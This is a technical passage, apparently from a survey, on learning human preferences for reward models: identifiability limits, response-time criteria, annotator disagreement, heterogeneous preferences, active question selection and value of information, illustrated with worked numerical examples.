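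In the traveller example, the absurd explanations are easy to state. The one in the last row of the table is as complex as the sensible account but reverses it.

| What the traveller values | How the traveller acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does whatever we observe, regardless of values |
| Doing exactly what we observe | Always takes the most valued action |
| Avoiding exactly what we observe | Always takes the least valued action |
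| The opposite of what we would sensibly infer | Reverses the values, then plans as we would sensibly infer |

The Bradley-Terry model includes the last of these. Weights of −0.8 and −0.2 with β = −1 predict the same choices as weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with β = 1. The negative values describe a traveller who dislikes saving time and money but usually picks the option they like less.

Step 3 has a one-line proof, but step 6 is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal evidence. Describing a bias requires saying how strong it is in each situation and explaining, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People and cultures also differ in what they judge to be rational, and a person sometimes changes their mind about this during an experiment. Even if step 6 were false, the reversed explanation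 would remain. It is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible one, so a learner cannot use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers programming languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The length of a program depends on the language, and they accept that the sensible explanation is short in some languages. A designer who wanted to use one of those languages would have to know the sensible explanation already to build it.

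Other replies change the measure of simplicity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd explanations. Limiting the complexity of the values alone or of the planner alone also fails, because each absurd explanation has either trivial values or a trivial planner. Requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complex excludes the first three rows of the table, but a learner could meet that requirement by using the first row for half of all situations and the second row for the rest.

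A natural objection is that people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must then share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer preferences.

The result therefore gives less reason for scepticism than it first appears to. A learner that requires β to be positive already makes a normative assumption, though a safe one. The doubtful cases are more ordinary, such as the traveller who always forgets the luggage charge. Someone has to decide whether forgetting it counts as a mistake, because the choices alone can't determine that.

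A learner might also look at how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and decides to stay in. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. One version of Alice estimates her chances from the cards and stays in if she expects to win. Another estimates them from Bob's manner and stays in if she expects to lose. Both act the same way in this hand, but an observer who could read their decision procedures would see the difference. With a real brain, the observer would first have to work out which signals stand for "cards" and "winning".

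### How long the answer took

The time a person takes to answer is rough evidence of how they decided, and it is easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to study response time usually have time stamps.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people answer faster when they feel a larger difference between the options, in either direction. Experiments have long supported this. People take longer to judge which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and longer to choose between colours they like almost equally. The researchers don't need to know the exact relationship between difference and time, as long as it is the same for both answers.

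Their criterion for concluding that x is at least as good as y is

F_y(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_x(t) for every time t

Here p is the probability of choosing x, F_x(t) is the share of x answers given within time t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. The criterion requires that, by any time t, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. People answer faster when the felt difference is larger, so this means that differences above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y. If they do, the average difference cannot favour y, whatever the shape of the noise.

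In the earlier example, the felt difference was +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Suppose a choice takes two seconds when the difference is 2, four seconds when it is 1 and eight seconds when it is 0.5. In the last column, the difference in favour of y is reduced to 0.5.

| Clock stopped at | x chosen so far | y chosen so far | y chosen so far, if the −2 were −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
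| 3 seconds | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 60% | 40% | 40% |

In the changed example, x is never behind, so the criterion correctly reveals a preference for x. In the original one, y leads at three seconds and x leads from four seconds onwards. The criterion is not met in either direction, so the learner can draw no conclusion. (The theorem strictly requires felt differences without gaps between them, but spreading a little probability between the two values would not change this.)

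The response times prevent a mistake, but they are not enough to show that y is better. They show that the differences in favour of y are larger, but not by how much. If those differences were −1.2 instead of −2, the y answers would still be faster, but the average would be +0.12, in favour of x.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their criterion always recovers the right preference when the noise is symmetric, so someone who believes the Bradley-Terry model loses nothing by using it. The same holds for the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. One would expect this pattern if the usual choice was the preferred one, although average times are not enough to apply the criterion.

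If the learner assumes symmetry, response times can also rank options that the person has never compared. For each comparison, the learner takes the response time at the (1 − p)/p percentile for the more popular answer, where p is the proportion of times the person chooses that answer. When p is 0.8, this is the 25th percentile. Suppose a traveller usually chooses the train over both the bus and the coach, and this response time is longer for the bus. The train then beats the bus by less than it beats the coach, so the traveller prefers the bus to the coach.

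Response times do not resolve the other two ambiguities. If every felt difference doubled and the traveller took as long over a difference of 2 as they previously took over 1, the choices and times would stay the same, so the absolute strength of preference is still unknown. Someone who reliably picked what they liked less could also choose just as quickly as someone who picked what they liked more.

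Real response times also include time not spent deciding, such as reading time, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues name as a problem for future work. If reading adds the same delay to both answers, it does not affect the criterion for that pair, but it can distort comparisons between pairs. The problem is worse when reading time is linked to the answer. If a traveller tends to choose the train after reading the luggage rules, the train answers would be slow because of the reading, not because the preference is weak.

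Random distractions matter less when the same question is asked many times. With symmetric noise, the criterion still works if the delays are unrelated to the options. But if each question is asked only once, a single phone call can make a strong preference look weak by delaying the answer. A lapse can cause the opposite error, since someone who presses a button without reading will seem to have a very strong preference. So will a traveller who finds two trains equally good and picks one immediately.

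### Response times in reward models

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to use response times to train reward models while allowing for some of these problems. Their method groups comparisons that should be alike, for example those from one annotator, so that it never compares a fast annotator's times with a slow one's. Within each group, it uses only the order of the times and treats the quickest answer as the strongest preference.

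Let s₁, s₂, …, sₖ be the reward model's predicted utility differences for the comparisons in a group, each measured in favour of the chosen option and listed from the fastest answer to the slowest. Training tries to increase the product of these terms:

exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + exp(sⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(sₖ) + 1)

The product is large when the predicted differences are all positive and follow the order of the speeds. With one comparison in the group, the formula becomes exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), the Bradley-Terry model, so comparisons without a recorded time can go into the same training set.

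In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same performance. Kaufmann and colleagues gave the simulated annotators different speeds and tried several models of how people choose, but in every model response times depended on the strength of preference. The simulations therefore test how well the method uses this signal, but not whether real annotators' response times contain it.

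Response times did poorly on real data. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies from language models, with four people judging each comparison. They trained reward models with different measures of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking them by whether annotators called their own preference clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

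Besides choosing, annotators rated how strong their preference was, judged the replies on several qualities and explained their decisions. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these extra tasks hid any link between response time and preference strength. A simpler task might produce more useful response times. For now, the best result on real data comes from agreement between people, which is not the same as the strength of one person's preference.

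### Priorities about the whole rule

Response times cannot help reveal a value that has no effect on the answers. Flanigan and Si show that a value can have no effect when it concerns how a system treats people across many decisions. A person may want benefits to go to different groups in fair proportion, nobody to be left with too little, or the system to decide the same way in two cases that differ only in someone's ethnicity. Nobody can tell from a single case whether a system meets any of these standards.

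Suppose a person is awarding two grants from a fund, and the candidates for each are their niece and a stranger. The person gives a weight of 0.9 to dividing the grants between the two candidates and 0.1 to helping family.

| Outcome | Sharing | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the niece | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

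The learner asks whether the niece or the stranger should get the first grant. Sharing, the person's most important priority, favours whichever of them won't get the second grant, and does so equally strongly in either case. If the person gives both possibilities equal consideration, sharing therefore favours neither candidate, leaving only the family priority, which always favours the niece. With β = 10, the person chooses her 62% of the time for each grant.

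A learner that treats each case separately will conclude that the person cares only about family, and will give both grants to the niece. This outcome is worth 0.10 to the person, when another was worth 0.95. The error doesn't show in the fit, because someone who cared only about family and had β = 1 would also choose the niece 62% of the time. The learner mistakes the priority it missed for inconsistency, just as the size of the weights can be confused with β.

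Flanigan and Si prove that a cleverer learner, even one designed to allow for such a priority, could not recover the missing weight from case-by-case comparisons. The proof requires the priority to be equally strong in both directions and the person to treat all possible decisions elsewhere alike. But a real person might assume, for example, that the stranger will get the second grant, and answer accordingly. A designer can also state in the question who will get the second grant, so that the answer reveals something about sharing. This is easy with two grants, but not when a system will make thousands of decisions.

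When the pull is not quite equal, the priority affects the answers, but the learner can badly misread it. Suppose the person wants 55% of grants to go to one town and 45% to another, and again there are two to award. The score for an allocation is minus the sum of the squared gaps between each town's actual and intended share. Giving the first grant to the larger town improves the score by 0.60 if the second goes to the smaller town. Giving it to the smaller town improves the score by 0.40 if the second goes to the larger one. If the other grant is equally likely to go to either town, the person leans towards the larger town on both questions. A learner that considers each grant separately will therefore give both to the larger town, which scores −0.405, although one grant each would score −0.005.

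Flanigan and Si therefore propose asking people for their priorities directly, an approach they call priority-aware learning. The person first describes in words how the system should and should not behave. The learner turns each description into a formula that scores whole decision rules, then uses comparison questions to estimate the weight of each priority. It also asks for the reasons behind the answers. If a reason brings up a new priority, the learner adds it to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers. Because it has the formula for proportional shares, it would not infer from the answers about the two towns that the person wants to give one town everything.

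The proposal is untested, and the learner would still need other kinds of question. If a priority has no effect on case-by-case comparisons, they cannot show its weight even after the person has named it, so the learner would have to ask about whole patterns of decisions. Translating words into formulas is also uncertain. "Save as many people as possible" could mean doing so in most cases or without exception, and the person may not have decided which. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner keep several interpretations and ask again when the difference would affect a decision.

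Stated priorities are also useful because a person who explains an answer may say that it was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot provide this kind of information. But they caution against simply adopting people's own accounts of their values and rationality, since these accounts can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

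## One undecided person or several people who disagree

So far, all the answers have come from one person. Developers of language models usually pool answers from many annotators and fit a single reward model to them, so answers may also conflict because the annotators want different things.

Suppose a hundred annotators compare a blunt reply with a gentle one, and fifty choose each. They may all have been undecided and chosen at random, or fifty may firmly prefer the blunt reply and fifty the gentle one. A reward model fitted to these votes gives the replies equal rewards in both cases. That is a fair summary if the annotators were undecided, but if they disagree, it matches nobody's preference, and either reply will be wrong for half the users. Collecting more votes of this kind doesn't distinguish the two cases, because ten thousand annotators would also split evenly in both.

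### Asking each annotator twice

Asking each annotator the same question twice distinguishes indecision from disagreement. Annotators who choose at random repeat their first answer half the time, while those with firm preferences always repeat it. Ten annotators are enough to detect a difference this large, because the chance that ten people choosing at random would all repeat their answers is only 1 in 1,024.

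Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a measurement. Each annotator has a lean m, the chance of choosing the first reply minus the chance of choosing the second. The variance of m across annotators is the persistent disagreement τ, which is 0 when everyone has the same lean and 1 for two firm camps of equal size. It can be calculated from two rates:

τ = 2 × (D_between − D_within)

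D_between is the chance that two different annotators disagree, and D_within is the chance that one annotator answers differently on two occasions. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, and m is an annotator's average answer, then the average product of two answers is the average of m² when they come from the same annotator and the square of the average m when they come from different ones. These two averages differ by the variance of m. The chance of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2, so D_between − D_within is half the variance of m.

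Some annotators may also have no preference and would say so if the form allowed it. The table compares five populations that all split evenly when forced to choose:

| Population | Repeat answers that agree | "I cannot decide", if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 whose preference changes from moment to moment | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 undecided | 50% | 100% |
| Two firm camps of 40, and 20 undecided | 90% | 20% |
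| Two camps of 50 who slip on 5% of answers | about 90% | 0% |

A learner cannot distinguish the last two rows using repeats alone, or the first two using a third answer alone. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it needs both kinds of data to determine the majority's lead, the persistent disagreement and the undecided share. A 70–30 split is also ambiguous. It may come from firm camps of 70 and 30, or from 40 firm supporters and 60 people who choose at random, in which case nobody prefers the losing reply.

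The formula for τ assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent given their lean. If coin flippers remember their first answer and repeat it, they look like two firm camps. If they deliberately vary their answers, as many people do when choosing between the same lotteries repeatedly, they contradict themselves more than half the time and τ is negative. Annotators can also differ persistently without having different values. One may always read "helpful" as "thorough" and another as "brief".

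Measuring all this for a single comparison takes many answers. In the simulations, the learner had to classify disagreement as noise, lasting differences or indecision. For 95% reliability on one comparison, the proven bound requires about 9,000 repeated pairs, 36,000 single answers and 570 answers with a third option. The simulated learner did well with 512 single answers, at most 64 repeated pairs and at most 64 answers with a third option, which is still far more than most comparisons in a preference dataset receive. Estimating an average takes far fewer answers per comparison. If one annotator answers each of a thousand comparisons twice and a second annotator answers each once, the rates of disagreement within and between annotators give the average τ for the dataset, but they don't show which comparisons it comes from.

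### Seven undecided votes

Letting people say they are undecided can also change who wins a vote. McElfresh and colleagues, who ran the kidney studies, give an invented example with 16 voters. When everyone must choose, X wins by 10 to 6. When people may say they are undecided, seven do, and Y wins by 5 to 4.

| Treatment of the undecided | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force them to choose | 10 | 6 | X |
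| Drop them | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Give half a vote to each side | 7.5 | 8.5 | Y |

If the nine decided people voted the same way on both ballots, six of the seven undecided people chose X under pressure and one chose Y. Splitting their votes evenly ignores this lean. X wins if more than about 57% of the undecided would choose it. The kidney votes implied that 71% of undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient. If the same share of the undecided chose X here, it would win by about 9 to 7.

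The model of Saravanan and colleagues assumes that undecided people split evenly when forced to choose. If so, X should lead by the same number of votes on both ballots, but here X goes from four votes ahead to one behind. The kidney votes also contradicted this assumption. Where it fails, a forced vote combines settled preferences with whatever undecided people use to break ties.

No counting rule is right for every kind of indecision. If six of the seven slightly preferred X, the forced result is a reasonable majority decision. If they picked X because it came first on the page, their votes should not count, and Y should win. If all seven meant that chance should decide, a lottery has seven votes, more than either option. If they lacked information, the vote was held too early. When there are fewer undecided voters than the leader's margin, they cannot change the result, so the organiser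 doesn't need to know what they meant. Here there are seven and the margin is one, so the organiser should ask them before declaring a winner.

Developers who train a reward model also have to choose how to count undecided votes, and they usually have no second ballot with which to measure how much that choice matters.

### What varied questions reveal about a mixed population

Putting different questions to different annotators is not enough to reveal the camps without repeats. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows this for annotators who each have a set of weights on known features, choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and answer one two-way comparison. Even with infinitely many such annotators, the answers do not determine how the weights are distributed across the population.

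The proof assumes that half the annotators have weights w and the other half have −w. If the first half choose an option with probability p, the second half choose it with probability 1 − p, so the average is ½. This holds for every comparison, so the population looks exactly like one in which everyone is indifferent between all the options.

The same reasoning applies to uneven populations. Adding equal numbers of two opposite types changes the choice rates in the same way as adding people who always flip a coin. Single two-way answers therefore show only how much each type outnumbers its opposite. A population with 70% of one type and 30% of its opposite has the same choice rates on every comparison as one with 40% of the first type and 60% who are indifferent.

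A choice among three options removes the ambiguity. Suppose a blunt reply, a mixed one and a gentle one have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for one camp and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. Any two of them split the population evenly. But when each annotator picks a favourite from all three, the results differ:

| Population | Blunt | Mixed | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

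Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. Jeremy Fox and others proved in 2012 that one choice per person among at least three options can identify the whole distribution. The options must vary enough in every feature, the weights must be unrelated to which options a person sees, and extreme weights must be sufficiently rare. The choice probabilities must also follow the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. If people instead tend to pick the middle option as a compromise, two camps could look indifferent. The third option is another reply, so annotators still have no way to report that they are undecided.

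Many two-way answers from the same annotator can also distinguish indecision from disagreement. With enough varied comparisons, a learner can solve for that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a language model has thousands. Telling two particular populations apart takes far fewer comparisons. If annotators who choose blunt over mixed also tend to choose mixed over gentle, they are not all choosing at random. A pair of related questions like this reveals the disagreement without relying on people to forget an earlier answer.

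Chidambaram and colleagues tested the benefit of a third option on simulated annotators, each of whom gave one answer. Two personality types with exactly opposite weights made up 30% of the population each, and a third type made up 40%. The learning method alternates between two steps. It estimates how probably each annotator belongs to each type, then trains one language model per type on the answers weighted by those probabilities. The table shows how often the best model for each type predicted its preferences:

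| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Grouped, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Grouped, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The single model learned something about the third type and almost nothing about the two opposing ones. Offering three options improved the results for the opposing types, but their models still performed far worse than those trained with known types. A choice among three options can carry more information than a choice between two, so better identification may not explain the whole improvement.

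### Whose preferences count for more

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single model that has to serve everybody should maximise the average reward across types of user. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal that average. Suppose 70% of users prefer x by 1 unit and 30% prefer y by 3 units. The average favours y by 0.2. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses x 73% of the time and the second 5%, so x gets 53% of the votes, and a reward model fitted to those votes gives x the higher reward.

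This happens because the logistic curve flattens. Tripling the strength of a preference raises the chance of the favoured reply only from 73% to 95%. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general effect, in which standard pooling gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about the annotators brings a substantial improvement, and full feedback from each type of user lets a learner find the best single policy. Without such information, no estimator in a broad standard class can recover how much the reward difference varies between users. Averaging across users also requires a common scale of utility, which their choices do not supply.

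### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning for a large reward model usually starts with a pool of prompts, each with two candidate replies. The learner scores the unlabelled pairs, sends the most useful batch to annotators, refits the model, and repeats the process. One common score, D-optimal design, favours the pairs that most shrink the region of plausible weights. It does not account for which preferences the learner has already settled.

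*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun, aims to identify the preferred reply in every pair in the pool. The learner keeps an error margin around each estimated utility difference, and its greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

error margin − |estimated difference|

A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a margin of 1.5 scores −0.5. The sign of the difference is already clear, so more answers about this pair would be wasted. A pair with a difference of 0.1 and a margin of 0.4 scores 0.3 and is worth asking about.

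Zhao and Jun also prove how many answers a second, more elaborate algorithm needs. It works in rounds, drops pairs as their signs become clear and, at the end, collects fresh answers for a final fit. The main term of the bound is proportional to

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of V/d²

Here an allocation is the share of questions given to each pair, d is a pair's true utility difference, and V measures how imprecisely that allocation estimates it. The hardest pair therefore determines how many questions are needed. This guarantee is the first for the problem that adapts to the difficulty of the particular pool. Zhao and Jun show that no method can improve on its main term by more than logarithmic factors and a constant that worsens when some utility differences are very large.

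The analysis of the greedy rule includes an example in which each pair depends on its own feature. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, 99 have a utility difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on uncertainty needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers, while the greedy rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

Even so, about half of those 200 answers go to the near-tie. The theory allows only two-way answers and excludes exact ties, which would require infinitely many answers. It also assumes a single set of true weights. If annotators split evenly on a pair, the pooled difference is zero and its sign never becomes clear. The greedy rule will keep selecting that pair, although more answers cannot settle it.

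On Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other active rules. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, in batches of 50 answers, and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while always asking about the pair closest to a tie started slowly and caught up. In a second test, the reward models picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The results favoured the greedy rule over all five alternatives, but some confidence intervals included zero. The dataset has one fixed label per pair, so these tests could not measure what happens when annotators disagree or change their minds.

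### Keeping track of uncertainty in a neural network

Information gain requires a posterior, and a bell-shaped posterior over a million parameters needs a table of a million by a million numbers to describe how the parameters vary together. For 200 quantities, the table has only 40,000 entries. The method of Zhou and Biyik uses this reduction:

1. Train the network briefly on a few answers and record how its parameters change.
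2. Find the 200 directions that capture most of this movement, and allow the network to vary only along them.
3. After each new answer, update a bell-shaped posterior over the 200 positions. The update, called an extended Kalman filter, treats the network's prediction as a straight line near the current estimate, so there is no need to retrain on earlier answers.
4. Draw 100 networks from the posterior and ask the question with the highest information gain.

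Zhou and Biyik compared the method with four others on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions in each. The method's active version learned fastest and fitted best in most tasks. It ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks, and over 40 times as fast as a method that samples the last layer's parameters.

The researchers tried three rules for actively choosing questions: information gain, disagreement between the sampled networks, and the entropy of the predicted answer. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. Policies trained on the rewards from the different active methods performed about equally well, so better reward models made little difference to the final behaviour.

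The simulated annotators in the main tests followed the Bradley-Terry model and could not say they were undecided. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a real crowd, none of the five methods fitted them well. They attribute this to the crowd's mixed preferences, since a bell-shaped posterior has one peak and suits a single annotator. They also leave open whether the method would work for reward models the size of today's language models.

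### Choosing whom to ask

When several annotators are available, the learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. In 2024, Pangpang Liu, Chengchun Shi and Will Wei Sun proposed selecting conversations and annotators together. Their method, dual active learning, extends D-optimal design with a model of each annotator's expertise.

A small calculation shows why the two choices belong together. Suppose two annotators share the same utilities, but one has a choice consistency β of 1 and the other of 2. If p is the chance of choosing the first reply, one answer carries information β² × p(1 − p) about the size of the utility difference:

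| Utility difference | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

On a near-tie, the consistent annotator's answer is four times as informative as the other annotator's. On a clear pair it is less informative, because the consistent annotator almost always picks the better reply, whether it is better by 3 or by 5. The other annotator occasionally picks the worse reply, and how often this happens shows how large the difference is. This holds only if those choices come from wavering, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and not from lapses.

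Modeling annotators' expertise makes sense when they are judging a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct. For tone or tact, it assumes a shared standard that may not exist. It also doesn't represent indecision, so an expert who finds two replies equally good and a careless annotator can both appear to choose at random on that pair.

The assumption is most harmful to minorities. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer blunt replies and 30% firmly prefer gentle ones. If a learner fits one set of weights to everyone, the minority will keep choosing replies that those weights rank lower. If β cannot be negative, the learner will estimate it as near zero for those annotators and stop sending them questions, since their answers appear to carry no information. Later answers will then come mostly from the majority and seem to confirm the weights. Repeating a few questions would expose the mistake,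 because the minority would give the same answers again, whereas careless annotators would contradict themselves.

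## When knowing more about preferences changes a decision

In Zhou and Biyik's tests, better reward models hardly improved the final behaviour. Learning more about preferences helps only if it can change what the learner does, and information gain does not measure whether it can.

Decision theory has a separate measure, the value of information. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now:

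value of a question = average over replies of (best expected utility after the reply) − best expected utility now

If the model is right, this is never negative, because the learner can always ignore the reply.

Suppose the learner is 60% sure that a person prefers A to B. Choosing the preferred option is worth 1 and choosing the other is worth 0. If the learner has to act now, it picks A and expects 0.6. It could first ask the person, who answers wrongly with probability p:

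| Error rate p | Reply | Chance of this reply | Probability that A is preferred | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 0.58 | 0.93 | A |
| 10% | B | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| 40% | A | 0.52 | 0.69 | A |
| 40% | B | 0.48 | 0.50 | either |

With 10% errors, the learner does best to choose whatever the person says. This is right 90% of the time, so the question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With 40% errors, the reply "B" only brings the learner to even odds. Always choosing A is then as good as any other plan, so the expected result stays at 0.6 and the question is worth nothing, even though its information gain is about 0.03 bits.

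### Answers that are useless alone and useful together

Two answers with 40% errors do have value, provided the errors are independent. In practice they would come from two different questions that bear on the same choice. Both replies point to B with probability 0.24, and the probability that the person prefers B then rises to 60%. Switching to B in those cases makes the learner right 60% of the time instead of 40%, a gain of 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. The last column subtracts a cost of 0.01 for each question:

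| Number of answers | Expected result | Value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 0.153 | 0.053 |

A learner that judges each question on its own will never ask the first of these, even though asking ten would be worthwhile. It could avoid this mistake by planning a whole series of questions. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, agree that planning ahead is better in principle, but consider it impractical for all but trivial problems.

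The learner can instead keep judging questions one at a time, but with a score that counts partial progress. Information gain does this, since it includes the first answer's 0.03 bits. The choice of score matters when answers are noisy. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that a standard greedy rule, nearly optimal for error-free answers, can do very badly with noisy ones. The paper proposes a different greedy rule and proves that it stays competitive with the best possible plan.

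### Choosing questions for the sake of the decision

Several methods nevertheless score questions by their value to the decision. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, designed one for recommending a single item from a catalogue. The learner keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution for each weight and takes the item with the highest expected utility as its current leader. For every rival, it estimates the expected loss from recommending the leader instead, which depends on how probably the rival is better and by how much:

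| Rival's estimated utility | Standard deviation | Chance that the rival is better | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below the leader | 0.1 | 16% | 0.008 |
| 1 below | 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 3 below | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

The first two rivals are equally likely to be better than the leader, but overlooking the second would cause ten times the loss. The learner asks the question that should most reduce the largest of these losses.

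Checking every pair in a catalogue of only 20 items took about ten seconds per question. Checking only pairs that included the current leader took about one second and lost almost nothing, because the best-scoring pair always included the leader after the second question. In simulations with catalogues of 120 computers and 506 houses, this restricted rule was among the best at every stage. The result is more convincing because the simulated users chose by a different formula from the one the learner assumed. But the rule was compared only with simple ones, such as asking about two random items or the two leading items, and not with information gain.

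A system can also recommend a shortlist and let the person pick from it. It might seem that a good shortlist and a good question require different options, since the first should contain things the person will like and the second should be informative. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under very general assumptions the same set is best for both purposes. For people who choose without error, the argument is:

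1. Take any set of options as a question. For each possible reply, find the item that the learner would recommend after hearing it.
2. Make a new shortlist from those items. A person who picks their favourite from it does at least as well as one who answers the original question and accepts the recommendation.
3. So for every question, there is a shortlist worth at least as much.
4. Any shortlist is also worth at least as much as a question, because after the person picks an item, the learner can always recommend that item.
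5. The best shortlist is therefore also the best question.

Suppose a learner is 60% sure that a traveller is time-minded and 40% sure that they are thrifty. As before, the train has utility 2.6 for the time-minded type and 1.4 for the thrifty type, and the bus has utility 1.4 and 2.6 respectively. A slightly less convenient train has utility 2.5 and 1.4. The two trains have the highest expected utilities of the three options, but a shortlist of both has an expected utility of only 2.12, the same as the better train alone. A shortlist of the better train and the bus has an expected utility of 2.6, because each type can choose its favourite. This shortlist is also the better question, because the learner can tell the traveller's type from their choice.

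With a constant error rate, the result still holds if the shortlist may contain fewer items than the maximum. With Bradley-Terry noise, the best shortlist is a nearly optimal question. The equivalence also saves computation. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that finding the most valuable question directly took two weeks for a catalogue of 506 items. A search that repeatedly replaces a set, as in steps 1 and 2, took 0.05 seconds, but it can stop at a set that is not the best.

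All these values count only the benefit of the next question, not of any that follow. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* proves that, by this measure, no question with a given number of possible replies is worth more than the best question of the form "which of these decisions is best?".

A recent paper, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026), applies the same aim to richer answers. It uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which a person says how many times better one option is than another. After every answer, the paper's method, ALEC, ranks the options again and asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. In simulations with 15 options and moderate noise, ALEC found the best option in 75.2% of runs using 45 of the 105 possible comparisons,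 while using all 105 found it in 76.1%. After 30 comparisons, ALEC found the best option in 68% of runs, against 61% for a rule that chose questions to make the whole set of estimates more precise, and so also asked about options that had no chance of winning.

### How well information gain serves as a substitute

Pallone and colleagues compared the two aims mathematically and by simulation. They imagine testing the learner after its last question by asking it to predict the person's true favourite among n randomly chosen options. Whatever questions the learner asked, its chance of a wrong prediction satisfies

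chance of error ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂ n

Here H is the entropy of the true favourite before any questions, and I is the information gained about the weights. After k questions, I is at most k times the channel's capacity.

Suppose the test has 16 options, each equally likely to be the favourite, so H is 4 bits. If the person answers each comparison question with a 10% chance of error, three replies carry at most 1.59 bits. The learner will be wrong at least (4 − 1.59 − 1)/4 = 35% of the time. After six questions the formula gives a negative number, so it no longer rules out any error rate. With only two options it never rules any out, because H is at most 1 bit.

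The bound shows that a learner needs information to predict well, but information doesn't guarantee good predictions. If someone answered a hundred questions about legroom, the learner would be no better at predicting their choices between trains with the same legroom.

In simulations, Pallone and colleagues compared information gain with a rule that minimises the expected error on a random two-option test. Each did better on its own measure, but the difference was small at every level of noise they tried. Information gain was also much faster to compute, so they could consider 149 papers from their collection in the time the other rule needed for 15.

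This is a good reason to use information gain when the learner will face many varied decisions. The test pairs came at random from the whole collection, so almost anything the learner found out about the person's tastes was relevant. When there is only one decision to make, much of that information is irrelevant, and ALEC's advantage over the rule that improved all the estimates suggests that this can make a substantial difference.

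The rules also differed on how many options to offer. Three options always scored better than two when measured in bits, because the simulated noise did not increase with the number of options. But two options gave lower prediction error when answers were noisy or the learner already knew a lot. At high noise, learners that offered three options learned nothing useful. Pallone and colleagues therefore warn against using entropy to decide how many options to show. Real people may do even worse than the simulation with long lists, since too many options can leave them unable to choose.

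### When to stop asking

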